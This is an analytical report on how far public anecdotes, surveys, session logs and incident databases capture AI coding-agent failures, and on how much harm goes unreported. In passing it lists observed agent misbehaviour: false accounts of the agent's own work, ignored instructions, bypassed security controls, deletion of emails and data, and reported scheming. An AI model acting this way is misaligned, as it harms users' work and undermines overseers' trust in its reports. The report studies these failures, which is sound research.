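Anecdotes are good for finding out what can go wrong, because one report is enough to add a kind of failure to the list. But a kind of failure will be missed if users cannot see it, nobody thinks it worth posting about, or the researchers do not recognise it.

*Babysitting AI Agents* drew its categories from Reddit posts. Its lead author first read posts from eight forums until each had supplied 15 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user did not expect. The team based its first categories on these 120 posts. A language model then searched successive samples of 1,635, 8,175 and 16,350 posts for missing categories, and the lead author reviewed its suggestions. The team stopped when a round produced nothing new. The search added six categories, for a total of 23.

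Meeting this stopping rule means that more posts from the same forums would probably add little, but they would still miss any kind of failure that users never notice. Shaffer Shane and colleagues faced the same limit on X. They found no clear case of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's displayed reasoning differs from its real reasoning, and thought this may be because users can't easily see it. They also found no sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, but ordinary users don't run tests. These gaps don't show that either behaviour is rare.

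In the one outside check of the 23 categories, the researchers described them to 73 people who regularly use agents, and each category had been experienced by at least one of them. So the list does not rest on forum posts alone, although the survey could not show how much the forums had missed.

### Reddit counts and users' experience

In the 4,367 Reddit posts that described a failure, the researchers' classifier found 6,623 instances. The most common, at 15.4%, was an agent that kept running without making progress. Ignored instructions made up 13.0%, departures from an agreed plan 11.5% and false accounts of the agent's own work 10.3%. These percentages describe the failures people posted about, which may not be the ones users meet most often.

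The survey tested that assumption directly. In July and August 2026, each of the 73 participants read descriptions of five of the 23 failures, each with a short scenario based on real posts. They then answered whether they had experienced the failure themselves. Each failure received answers from 14 to 17 people. For some failures the contrast with Reddit was striking:

| Failure | Share of failure instances on Reddit | Participants who had experienced it |
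|---|---|---|
| Runs on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Sounds more certain than it should | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposes private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Passes a check but misses the point of the task | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Defers to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flatters or apologises too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Bypasses a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

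Exposed information appeared more often on Reddit than undue deference did, but only one of 14 participants had experienced it. Across all 23 failures, the Spearman correlation between rank by frequency on Reddit and rank by number of participants affected was 0.031 (p = 0.89). This measure is 1 when two rankings match perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, so a failure's rank on Reddit gave essentially no information about how many participants had experienced it.

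Asking participants to recall incidents worked no better. Before showing them any scenarios, the researchers asked them to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific event that fitted the definition, and those events covered 14 of the 23 categories. The correlation between what people recalled and what they later recognised was −0.060. Nobody mentioned flattery, although 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. A survey that asks developers an open question about their worst experience would therefore have much the same weakness as a forum.

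These results are good evidence against reading Reddit shares as frequencies, but they do not prove that shares and frequencies are unrelated. With only 23 categories, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.4, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The answers for each category are also imprecise. If 11 of 17 people have experienced something, the figure for all similar users could plausibly be between about 41% and 83%. Errors of that size make a real correlation look weaker, but would probably not hide a very strong one.

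The survey also counted how many participants had ever seen a failure, rather than how often they saw it, so someone an agent had flattered once counted the same as someone it flattered every hour. A failure that a few people run into constantly and complain about each time could therefore be very common in use and on Reddit but rank low in the survey. The participants were not a sample of Reddit users either. Nearly half worked in software engineering and about a third in research, and the researchers had recruited them partly through their own institution.

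Like public reports, the survey misses failures that users never noticed. Participants tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing). Those they considered both serious and hard to notice included bypassed security controls and agents acting without asking. These ratings are partly guesses, because many came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating. But if the ratings are roughly right, forums and surveys will undercount some of the most serious failures.

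Anecdotes don't show how severe a failure is any better than they show how often it happens. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than did people who only thought it could happen. One participant described throwing away all of an agent's changes and redoing the fix by hand, yet called the failure "slightly serious" and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Users may learn to cope, or they may have experienced milder versions than the scenarios described. Either way, readers who know a failure only from a vivid post may judge it more harshly than people who have experienced it.

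### The 4.9-fold rise on X

Researchers need less information to show whether failures are increasing than to show how common they are. If people post about 1% of each month's failures on X, the posts will greatly undercount failures, but their number will still rise and fall with the number of failures. This only works if the share of failures that people post stays about the same, and researchers keep searching and counting in the same way. To conclude that agents are behaving worse, and not just that there are more of them, researchers also need to know how much people used them.

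The best-known trend claim comes from Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who compared the first month of their study with the last. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Between 12 October and 12 November 2025 they counted 65 unique incidents of scheming or related behaviour. Between 9 February and 12 March 2026 they counted 319, which is 4.9 times as many.
2. Posts that their screening model flagged as being about such behaviour, whether or not they contained good evidence, rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,450. Posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.
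3. More talk about the subject therefore cannot explain the whole rise in incidents.
4. The rest may reflect more scheming in the real world, because models have become more prone to it, because people use agents more, or both.

The first step is fairly reliable as a count of what appeared on X. The same model scored every post by the same rules, so the rise does not come from a change in scoring. The tiny p-value shows that the difference is far too large to be random day-to-day variation, but it does not show what changed.

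Comparing the second and third steps shows that incidents grew faster than flagged posts. The share of flagged posts confirmed as incidents rose from about 0.2% to 0.6%. If that share had stayed the same, there would have been about 111 incidents in the last month instead of 319.

Worse behaviour could explain that growing share, but so could greater use of agents. If an agent misbehaves in one session in a thousand, and one affected user in ten posts about it with a screenshot, then 650,000 sessions would produce 65 incidents and 3.19 million would produce 319, although no session had become riskier. This growth in use would not show up in the number of flagged posts, because many of them come from people discussing AI in general or using chatbots that cannot delete anything.

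New products could have the same effect. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run a user's email and other accounts, came out in November 2025, and several new coding models followed before March. A model that misunderstands an instruction in a chat window gives a bad answer, but one with access to an inbox can delete hundreds of emails. That access would raise the risk to users even if the model's tendencies had not changed.

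Posting habits may also have changed. If users learned from widely shared cases to attach a screenshot of the whole exchange, a larger share of the same kinds of failures would score high enough to be counted. Famous cases such as OpenClaw's deletion of a user's emails may have encouraged people with similar stories to post, and removing duplicates cannot correct for that.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge all of these possibilities. They write that the growth might reflect more attention to high-quality evidence, and that their method cannot reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme. Their abstract is less careful. It describes a 4.9-fold increase in "monthly real-world incidents", where "reported incidents" would have been accurate.

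Later figures from the same project cast doubt on a steady climb. The researchers' institute now runs it as the Loss of Control Observatory, with British government funding. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. June's total was about half the 319 of February and March, and July's was back near that earlier level. It's hard to believe that agents' behavior changed that much so quickly. New releases, news coverage or changes in the counting method seem at least as likely to have moved the numbers. If people used agents much more in July than in March, the rate per session may have fallen.

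The headlines left out this context. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's news monitor, treats the story about the July count as an event in its own right, and the entry's automated explanation refers to "multiple realized harms". The observatory stressed that most of its incidents had caused no significant real-world harm.

A trend in incidents can depend on the total they are measured against. The OECD notes on its site that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the share would also fall if the media published more about other AI topics. Between January 2025 and June 2026, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31.43% to 20.65% of the failure instances from Reddit in *Babysitting AI Agents*, while wasted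 time and resources took up a growing share. The paper suggests that models got better at following instructions and that users gave them larger tasks. But one kind of failure can shrink as a share without becoming any less common if other kinds increase.

The rival explanations for the rise on X predict different things, and the right data could separate them:

| Possible cause of the rise | What researchers should find if it is right |
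|---|---|
| Models misbehave more | Newer models fail more often than older ones on the same tasks in the same harness |
| People use agents more | Vendors' usage figures grow as fast as the incidents, so that incidents per session stay level |
| New products allow more damage | The rise is concentrated among people who switched to those products |
| People post more readily | In a fixed group that shares all its session logs, failures stay level while posts about them increase |

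There may be more than one cause. Outsiders could run the model comparison themselves, although old versions are not always still available. They depend on the vendors for usage figures, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues likewise point to developers' internal monitoring as the source for base rates.

### Rates and comparisons between products

Estimating how often agents fail is harder still, because it requires both the amount of use and the share of failures that people report. The number of reports is roughly the product of three quantities:

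reports = sessions × failures per session × share of failures reported

A collection of anecdotes gives only the number of reported incidents. Many combinations of failure rate and reporting rate could produce that number, so the failure rate could be high or low.

Report counts are a fair comparison of two products' safety only if both products have the same number of sessions and their users are equally likely to report damage. For example, agent A might run a million sessions and cause damage in one of every thousand, while agent B runs 100,000 sessions and causes damage in five of every thousand. If users report 1% of the damage in both cases, there will be ten reports about A and five about B, although B is five times as dangerous per session.

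Based on the figures in *Babysitting AI Agents*, about 4.4% of the posts in r/ClaudeAI described a failure, compared with about 1.2% in r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models on their own computers. This difference doesn't show that Claude is nearly four times as unreliable, because many people in r/LocalLLaMA discuss hardware or new models and may not be using an agent at all. The kinds of complaints also differ. Reports of agents that kept running without making progress were especially common in the forums for local models, perhaps because small home systems handle long tasks badly. A researcher who studied only one forum would therefore get a different ranking of failures as well as a different total.

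A fair comparison would give both agents the same tasks, permissions and safeguards, and count every failure whether or not a user complained. Anecdotes could help choose the tasks. If many people describe deletions during disk cleanups, a test without cleanups would miss something important.

### Voluntary reports in medicine and aviation

British drug regulators collect voluntary reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients through the Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite the scheme in defence of their own method, because its reports are valuable together even though nobody can guarantee that each one is right.

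Voluntary reports of drug side effects are valuable even though most side effects are never reported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that had looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had not been. Regulators can still learn from the reports they do receive. If liver damage makes up a much larger share of the reports about one drug than of those about others, they have reason to investigate, even without knowing how many patients it affects.

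The same approach could work for coding agents. If deletions made up 30% of the complaints about one agent and 5% of those about its rivals, its vendor should look for a fault in how the agent handles files. The difference would be a reason to test but not a measure of risk, because the agent might have unusually many users who ask it to clean up disks, or one famous deletion might have prompted other users to report theirs.

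In other ways medicine has an easier task. A drug keeps the same composition for years, while a coding agent can change several times in a month, and a user may not know which model was running. Prescription records also show roughly how many people take a drug, and medical assessors can ask a doctor for the patient's notes. But a coding agent's session log can contain every command, and researchers can repeat a deletion safely on a spare computer, while no one would deliberately cause liver damage to study a drug.

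Social media posts have performed much worse than official reports as a warning system for drugs. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Caster et al., 2018) reports how well Twitter and Facebook posts picked out known side effects in WEB-RADR, a European research project. On the project's own list of known safety problems, the posts scored between 0.47 and 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The World Health Organization's database of official reports scored between 0.64 and 0.69.

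That result may be too pessimistic for coding agents. The posts dated from 2012 to 2015, when software was much worse at interpreting informal language, and users of coding agents can attach a transcript of what happened, which a patient reporting dizziness cannot. But it would take a similar test to show whether posts on X or Reddit do better. Researchers could list faults that vendors have confirmed, such as Gemini CLI's unenforced deny rules, and note when each appeared and when the vendor acknowledged it. They could then check whether complaints rose before the acknowledgment. They would also need to count how often a similar rise was not followed by a confirmed fault, because people would soon ignore a warning system that flagged dozens of imaginary faults.

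Pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation have been able to report unsafe situations to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, since 1976. NASA's analysts can call a reporter back for missing details, and NASA removes names before adding reports to its public database. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person files a report within ten days. The programme mainly helps people understand how close calls happen, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues hope that minor misbehaviour by AI systems can give early warning in a similar way.

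A developer who lets an agent delete a database has no such protection. No neutral body follows up with questions, and forum users may respond with ridicule. Developers who post are therefore likely to differ from those who stay silent even more than pilots who report differ from other pilots.

NASA also warns against using its database's report counts to measure how common a problem is. The reports are not a random sample, and some groups are more likely to file them than others. Aviation at least has radar data and flight-hour records for calculating rates. According to NASA, the number of reports about a type of event shows only that at least that many events probably occurred. A count of posts on X does not establish even that minimum, because several posts can describe the same deletion and some of the deletions may never have happened.

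## Estimating how much goes unreported

Nobody has measured what share of the harm from coding agents goes unreported. To estimate it, researchers need to compare public reports with a second source of information about the same kind of event, such as session logs, another database or a survey. All of these sources exist in some form, but each has serious gaps.

### From a harm to a database entry

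A harm usually has to pass six steps to get into an incident database. Somebody must notice it, attribute it to the agent, think it worth telling and tell it in public. A cataloguer must then find the account and accept it under the database's rules. The share of harms that end up in the database is the product of six probabilities:

share recorded = P(noticed) × P(attributed) × P(thought worth telling) × P(told in public) × P(found) × P(accepted)

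Each probability is conditional on the harm having passed every earlier step. For example, P(told in public) is the share of people who go public among those who noticed the damage, blamed the agent and thought the story worth telling.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that in one year agents cause 1,000 lasting losses and 100,000 cases of damage that somebody repairs.

| Step | Lasting losses that pass | Left of 1,000 | Repaired cases that pass | Left of 100,000 |
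|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 80% | 800 | 100% | 100,000 |
| Attributed to the agent | 75% | 600 | 90% | 90,000 |
| Thought worth telling | 50% | 300 | 5% | 4,500 |
| Told in public | 20% | 60 | 20% | 900 |
| Found by a cataloguer | 25% | 15 | 10% | 90 |
| Accepted | 80% | 12 | 20% | 18 |

Here 94% of the lasting losses never become public, and about 99% never enter the AI Incident Database. If repaired damage counts as harm, 99% of all cases never become public and 99.97% never enter the database. Adding wasted afternoons would bring the figures closer to 100%, because the database's rules exclude "ordinary inconvenience", so P(accepted) would be close to zero for those cases.

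Doubling any one of the six probabilities doubles the result, so the lowest one has the most room to improve. For lasting losses, the lowest is the chance that someone who thinks the loss worth telling does so in public. If everyone in that position did, the database would hold 60 lasting losses instead of 12. For repaired damage, the lowest is the chance that someone thinks the event worth telling at all. If everyone did, the database would hold 360 entries instead of 18. A simpler reporting form or protection from ridicule might therefore help with lasting losses, but would do little for repaired damage.

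Companies may not get past the fourth step for legal reasons. The AI Incident Database wanted them to contribute records of their own failures, but a note on its site says that after eight years this has not happened as hoped. The note says that suing for damages requires establishing a harm, and an incident record describes one.

The example also shows how selection distorts the record. Lasting losses make up 1% of the invented events but 40% of the database entries (12 of 30). Someone who knew only the database would overestimate how often agents' damage is permanent.

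If any one of the six probabilities is below one half, most harms go unrecorded, however high the other five are. This conclusion does not depend on the invented numbers. For more than half of all harms to reach the database, the six probabilities would have to average about 89% (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.5). For more than half to become public, the first four would have to average about 84%.

The formula is much less useful for producing an exact figure, because errors in the six guesses multiply. If each guess were twice as high as it should be, the result would be 64 times too high. Some events also become public in ways the formula doesn't cover. A security researcher can publish a theft that the victim never noticed, and the press learned of the Kiro outage from Amazon's employees. A full estimate would have to add such cases separately.

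### Comparing session logs with public reports

Session logs and public reports give very different pictures of how often damage can be undone. Tang and colleagues found damage to code or systems in 1,372 of their episodes, while Zhong and colleagues could judge recovery in 180 public reports:

| How hard the damage was to undo | Session logs | Public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,361 (99.2%) | 31% |
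| Possible with substantial effort | No such category | 29% |
| Hard to reverse (logs) or not fully recoverable (reports) | 11 (0.8%) | 40% |

The odds of an outcome are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it. In the logs, the odds that damage was hard to reverse are 11 to 1,361, or 0.008. In the reports, the odds that it was not fully recoverable are 40 to 60, or 0.67. The odds ratio, the second figure divided by the first, is about 80. If the cases that needed substantial effort also count as hard to reverse, the odds in the reports become 69 to 31 and the ratio rises to about 275.

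If both collections came from the same population of harms, the odds ratio would show how much more likely people are to report damage they can't easily undo. If people reported one in ten of the cases that were hard to undo, a ratio of 80 would mean they reported one in 800 of the easy ones, and a ratio of 275 would mean one in 2,750. The ratio alone could not show whether people reported one in ten of the hard cases or one in a thousand.

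But the populations differ, and several of the differences inflate the ratio. About 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified were leaks of secrets, which nobody can reverse. Their collection also includes 49 demonstrated attacks that may have caused no loss. And 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project, such as to system files, personal files or secrets, while only about 6% of the damage in the logs affected a computer's configuration or anything external.

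The logs come from developers who chose to publish them and who kept their projects on GitHub, so most had a remote copy of at least some of their code. SpecStory keeps its logs in the project folder, so an agent that wiped the whole folder could also have deleted the record of the session. The worst losses may therefore be missing from the logs.

However, developers often fix small problems without complaining, and the logs miss those cases. Including them would make lasting damage an even smaller share of the total and raise the ratio.

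The severity labels add more uncertainty because they are only 64% accurate, and the comparison rests on 11 episodes. If the model had mislabelled 27 of the 1,361 easy cases (2%), the odds ratio would fall from about 80 to 23. The researchers' check with a second model showed only that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of all episodes. At 2%, or about 320 episodes, the odds ratio would be about 2 if the total amount of damage stayed the same.

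People probably report permanent losses more readily than repaired ones, which fits what is known about near misses. But the factor of 80 or 275 doesn't measure the size of that difference.

### Estimating missing incidents from two databases

Biologists often estimate the size of an animal population with a method called capture-recapture. They might catch 20 fish in a pond, mark them and release them. If they later catch 16 fish and find marks on 6, they can infer that about 6/16 of the fish in the pond are marked. Since there are 20 marked fish, the pond should hold about 53 fish (20 × 16 ÷ 6).

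Two incident databases can take the place of the two catches. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied failures of all kinds of AI agents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, using AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. They found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with 6 in both. They concluded only that neither database was enough by itself. These numbers are the same as in the fish example, so the simple estimate is again 53 incidents. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples, gives (21 × 17 ÷ 7) − 1 = 50.

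The two databases together held 30 different incidents, so Chapman's estimate implies that about 20 were missing from both. The estimate is rough because there is so little data. A standard 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 28 to 72, and its lower end is below the 30 incidents already recorded.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes the two databases pick up incidents independently. Both link to media reports, so a well-covered incident has a good chance of entering both. Suppose agents cause 10,000 incidents, newspapers cover 50 of them, and each database picks its entries at random from those 50. Databases with 20 and 16 entries would then share about 20 × 16 ÷ 50, or 6.4. The formula would return a total of about 50, which is the number of incidents in the news and leaves out the other 9,950.

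The formula would probably underestimate even the number of incidents in the news, because some stories are much easier to find than others. Suppose the news covers 100 incidents, 10 of them famous. One database lists 8 of the famous incidents and 12 of the others, and a second lists 7 of the famous incidents and 9 of the others. On average, the databases would share 6.8 entries, most of them famous, and the formula would give an estimate of 47 incidents instead of 100.

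Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this kind of estimate by replaying recorded AI agent sessions on a system whose logs lost some of their lines when components failed. A separate ledger counted every action, so the true number was known. Theodoro set aside 23 runs because of technical problems. In the remaining 277, the method's 95% interval contained the true number only 10 times when it used two activity logs alone, and 269 times when it also used a record of the system's final state.

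Two databases that both rely on the news resemble the two activity logs, since they tend to miss the same events. But they have no equivalent of the final-state record. That would have to be a list compiled from a different source of information about damage, such as a data-recovery firm's customer records. The need for such a list can't be seen from the estimate. In one of Theodoro's simulations, changing which records the logs lost cut the share of correct intervals from about 95% to 19%, yet the intervals barely widened.

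The method also depends on recognising when two entries describe the same event. Wang and colleagues ran a wider search, using product names and tags as well as titles, and found 979 records, only 29 of them duplicates across the two databases. With those figures, the simple formula would put the total at more than 7,000 incidents. The 950 recorded would be about 13% of that total, compared with 60% based on the smaller set of titles.

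Some of that gap may come from missed matches, which make the overlap look too small and the estimate too high. Databases also differ in what they count as one event. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring (2026)*, the OECD's monitor processes articles in four-day windows and can split one event into several entries, while the AI Incident Database sometimes groups closely related events under one title.

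Kumar and colleagues warn that duplicates cannot show how many events were never disclosed or found. If a developer told nobody about an event, no search for reports can find it, so collecting more reports of other events will not add it to the count.

Researchers can estimate how many cases they missed by sampling a collection that contains them. Wang and colleagues did this with the database records their search had passed over. They read 280 of the 2,775 records and found 23 that belonged in their study, which suggests that they missed about 230 in all. They kept 695 incidents, so even a careful search of two databases seems to have found only about three quarters of the relevant entries.

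### Incidents on X that never reached the database

Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected their 698 incidents from X without relying on the news, so comparing them with the AI Incident Database tests the last two steps of the chain. They found that the database had "captured only a small fraction" of these incidents, but they gave no figure and did not explain how they matched the two collections.

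The database's growth sets a rough upper limit on how many of the 698 incidents from X it could include. It contained 1,200 incidents on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens (2026)*, one day after the start of the period that Shaffer Shane and colleagues studied. Wang and colleagues counted 1,505 on 17 June 2026, three months after that period ended. The database therefore gained about 300 entries, covering every kind of AI harm. Even if each matched a different incident from X, more than half of the 698 would be missing.

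This limit is approximate, because one entry can cover several events and the database already had a few of the incidents, such as the Replit deletion. Some entries may also have been added later, since recording an incident can take months. But the actual share is probably far below half, because most of the 300 entries are unlikely to concern the kind of misbehaviour the researchers were looking for.

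Most of the 698 incidents did limited or easily repaired harm, and the database's rules would rightly exclude many of them, so low coverage doesn't necessarily mean the editors failed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also point out that such incidents tend to be technical and lack the human interest that attracts reporters.

The comparison starts with people who had already posted a screenshot or a link to a conversation, so it can't show how many others said nothing. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect substantial under-reporting on X itself, partly because professional developers may be bound by confidentiality and less technical users may not recognise what they have seen.

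### Herb Sutter's poll

An anonymous poll can reach people who would never write a public post. In April 2026, the week the PocketOS story spread, the C++ expert Herb Sutter asked his blog readers whether they had seen an AI agent do harm (*Poll*, 2026). He had regularly heard from people at various companies about agents that escaped a sandbox, acted after being told not to, deleted live data, caused outages or wrote very insecure code. Readers could also answer that they had seen no harm.

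Voting took a few seconds and required no admission of guilt, which removed much of developers' reluctance to report failures. But the votes can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because readers chose whether to take part and had just seen a list of alarming failures and a link to Crane's account. Many were probably C++ programmers, who tend to be wary of AI. Masiero's *C++ Developers Use AI More Often, But Remain Skeptical* reports a Standard C++ Foundation survey in which almost 70% of respondents said they generally don't trust AI's answers. Distrustful programmers may notice more failures and be more eager to vote, although they may also use agents less.

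The wording causes a bigger problem, because Sutter asked about harm that readers had either observed themselves or heard about directly from someone who had. If 2% of developers have seen such harm, and each developer would hear about it from any of 20 colleagues who had seen it, about 35% could truthfully answer yes (1 − 0.98^21). One deletion in a large office could produce dozens of yes votes. The poll also did not ask whether anybody had reported the harm, so even a perfect sample of developers would not have shown what share went unreported.

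In a better survey, researchers would start with known events and find out whether anyone reported them. Tang and colleagues' eleven cases of hard-to-reverse damage would be an easy place to begin, because the logs are in public repositories and researchers could try to contact the owners. They would ask the owners whether anyone had described the event on a forum, on an issue tracker or to the vendor. If no more than two of the eleven had been reported, that would be fairly strong evidence that most such losses go unreported. If people reported half of such losses, a result that low would occur only about 3% of the time.

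The eleven cases may involve fewer than eleven developers. People who publish their session logs are probably more open than most, so a low reporting rate among them would be more convincing. Researchers could measure the rate directly, rather than infer it loosely from the odds ratio of 80, by putting the same questions to a few hundred of the developers whose damage was easy to reverse.

### How far "most" holds

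Most harms very likely go unreported if repaired damage counts as harm. Tang and colleagues found about one episode of damage to code or systems for every 15 sessions. The issue trackers of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI held 26,675 issues in December 2025. Even if each issue were a report of a separate episode, together they would cover only the damage expected from about 400,000 sessions. Zhong and colleagues put the number of coding agent users in the millions, and one million users would exceed that total with one session each.

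This argument has a wide margin for error. If the actual rate of damage were a tenth of the rate in the logs, the issues would account for the damage in 4 million sessions, or four sessions for each of a million users. Forums and social media add more reports, but most issues on the trackers are about ordinary bugs, not damage.

Most lasting losses probably go unreported, but this has not been established. In the logs, about one session in 1,900 caused damage that was hard to reverse. At that rate, a million users running 100 sessions each would have had about 53,000 such losses. Zhong and colleagues found roughly 72 public reports of harm that was not fully recoverable, some of them demonstrations. There would have to be about 370 times as many reports for half of the losses to be public.

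The number of sessions is an assumption, however, and the rate depends on eleven episodes with doubtful labels. If the true rate were a hundred times lower, there would be about 530 losses, and about 270 public reports would cover half of them. Zhong and colleagues could easily have missed 200 reports, since they did not search every forum. The claim about lasting losses is therefore wrong only if the rate estimated from the logs is far too high and Zhong and colleagues also missed many public reports, both of which are possible.

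The estimate also depends on what counts as "reported." This report counts a lost home directory described on Reddit as a reported incident, even if no database lists it. If only entries in the AI Incident Database count, the claim that most harms go unreported is much better supported for lasting losses as well, because the database lacked more than half of the incidents that users had already documented on X.

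These methods offer no evidence that the most severe harms, such as deaths or the billion-dollar losses in California's law, mostly go unreported. None of the logs, reports or databases discussed here contains a coding-agent accident on that scale, and such an accident would be much harder to keep quiet than a deleted folder.
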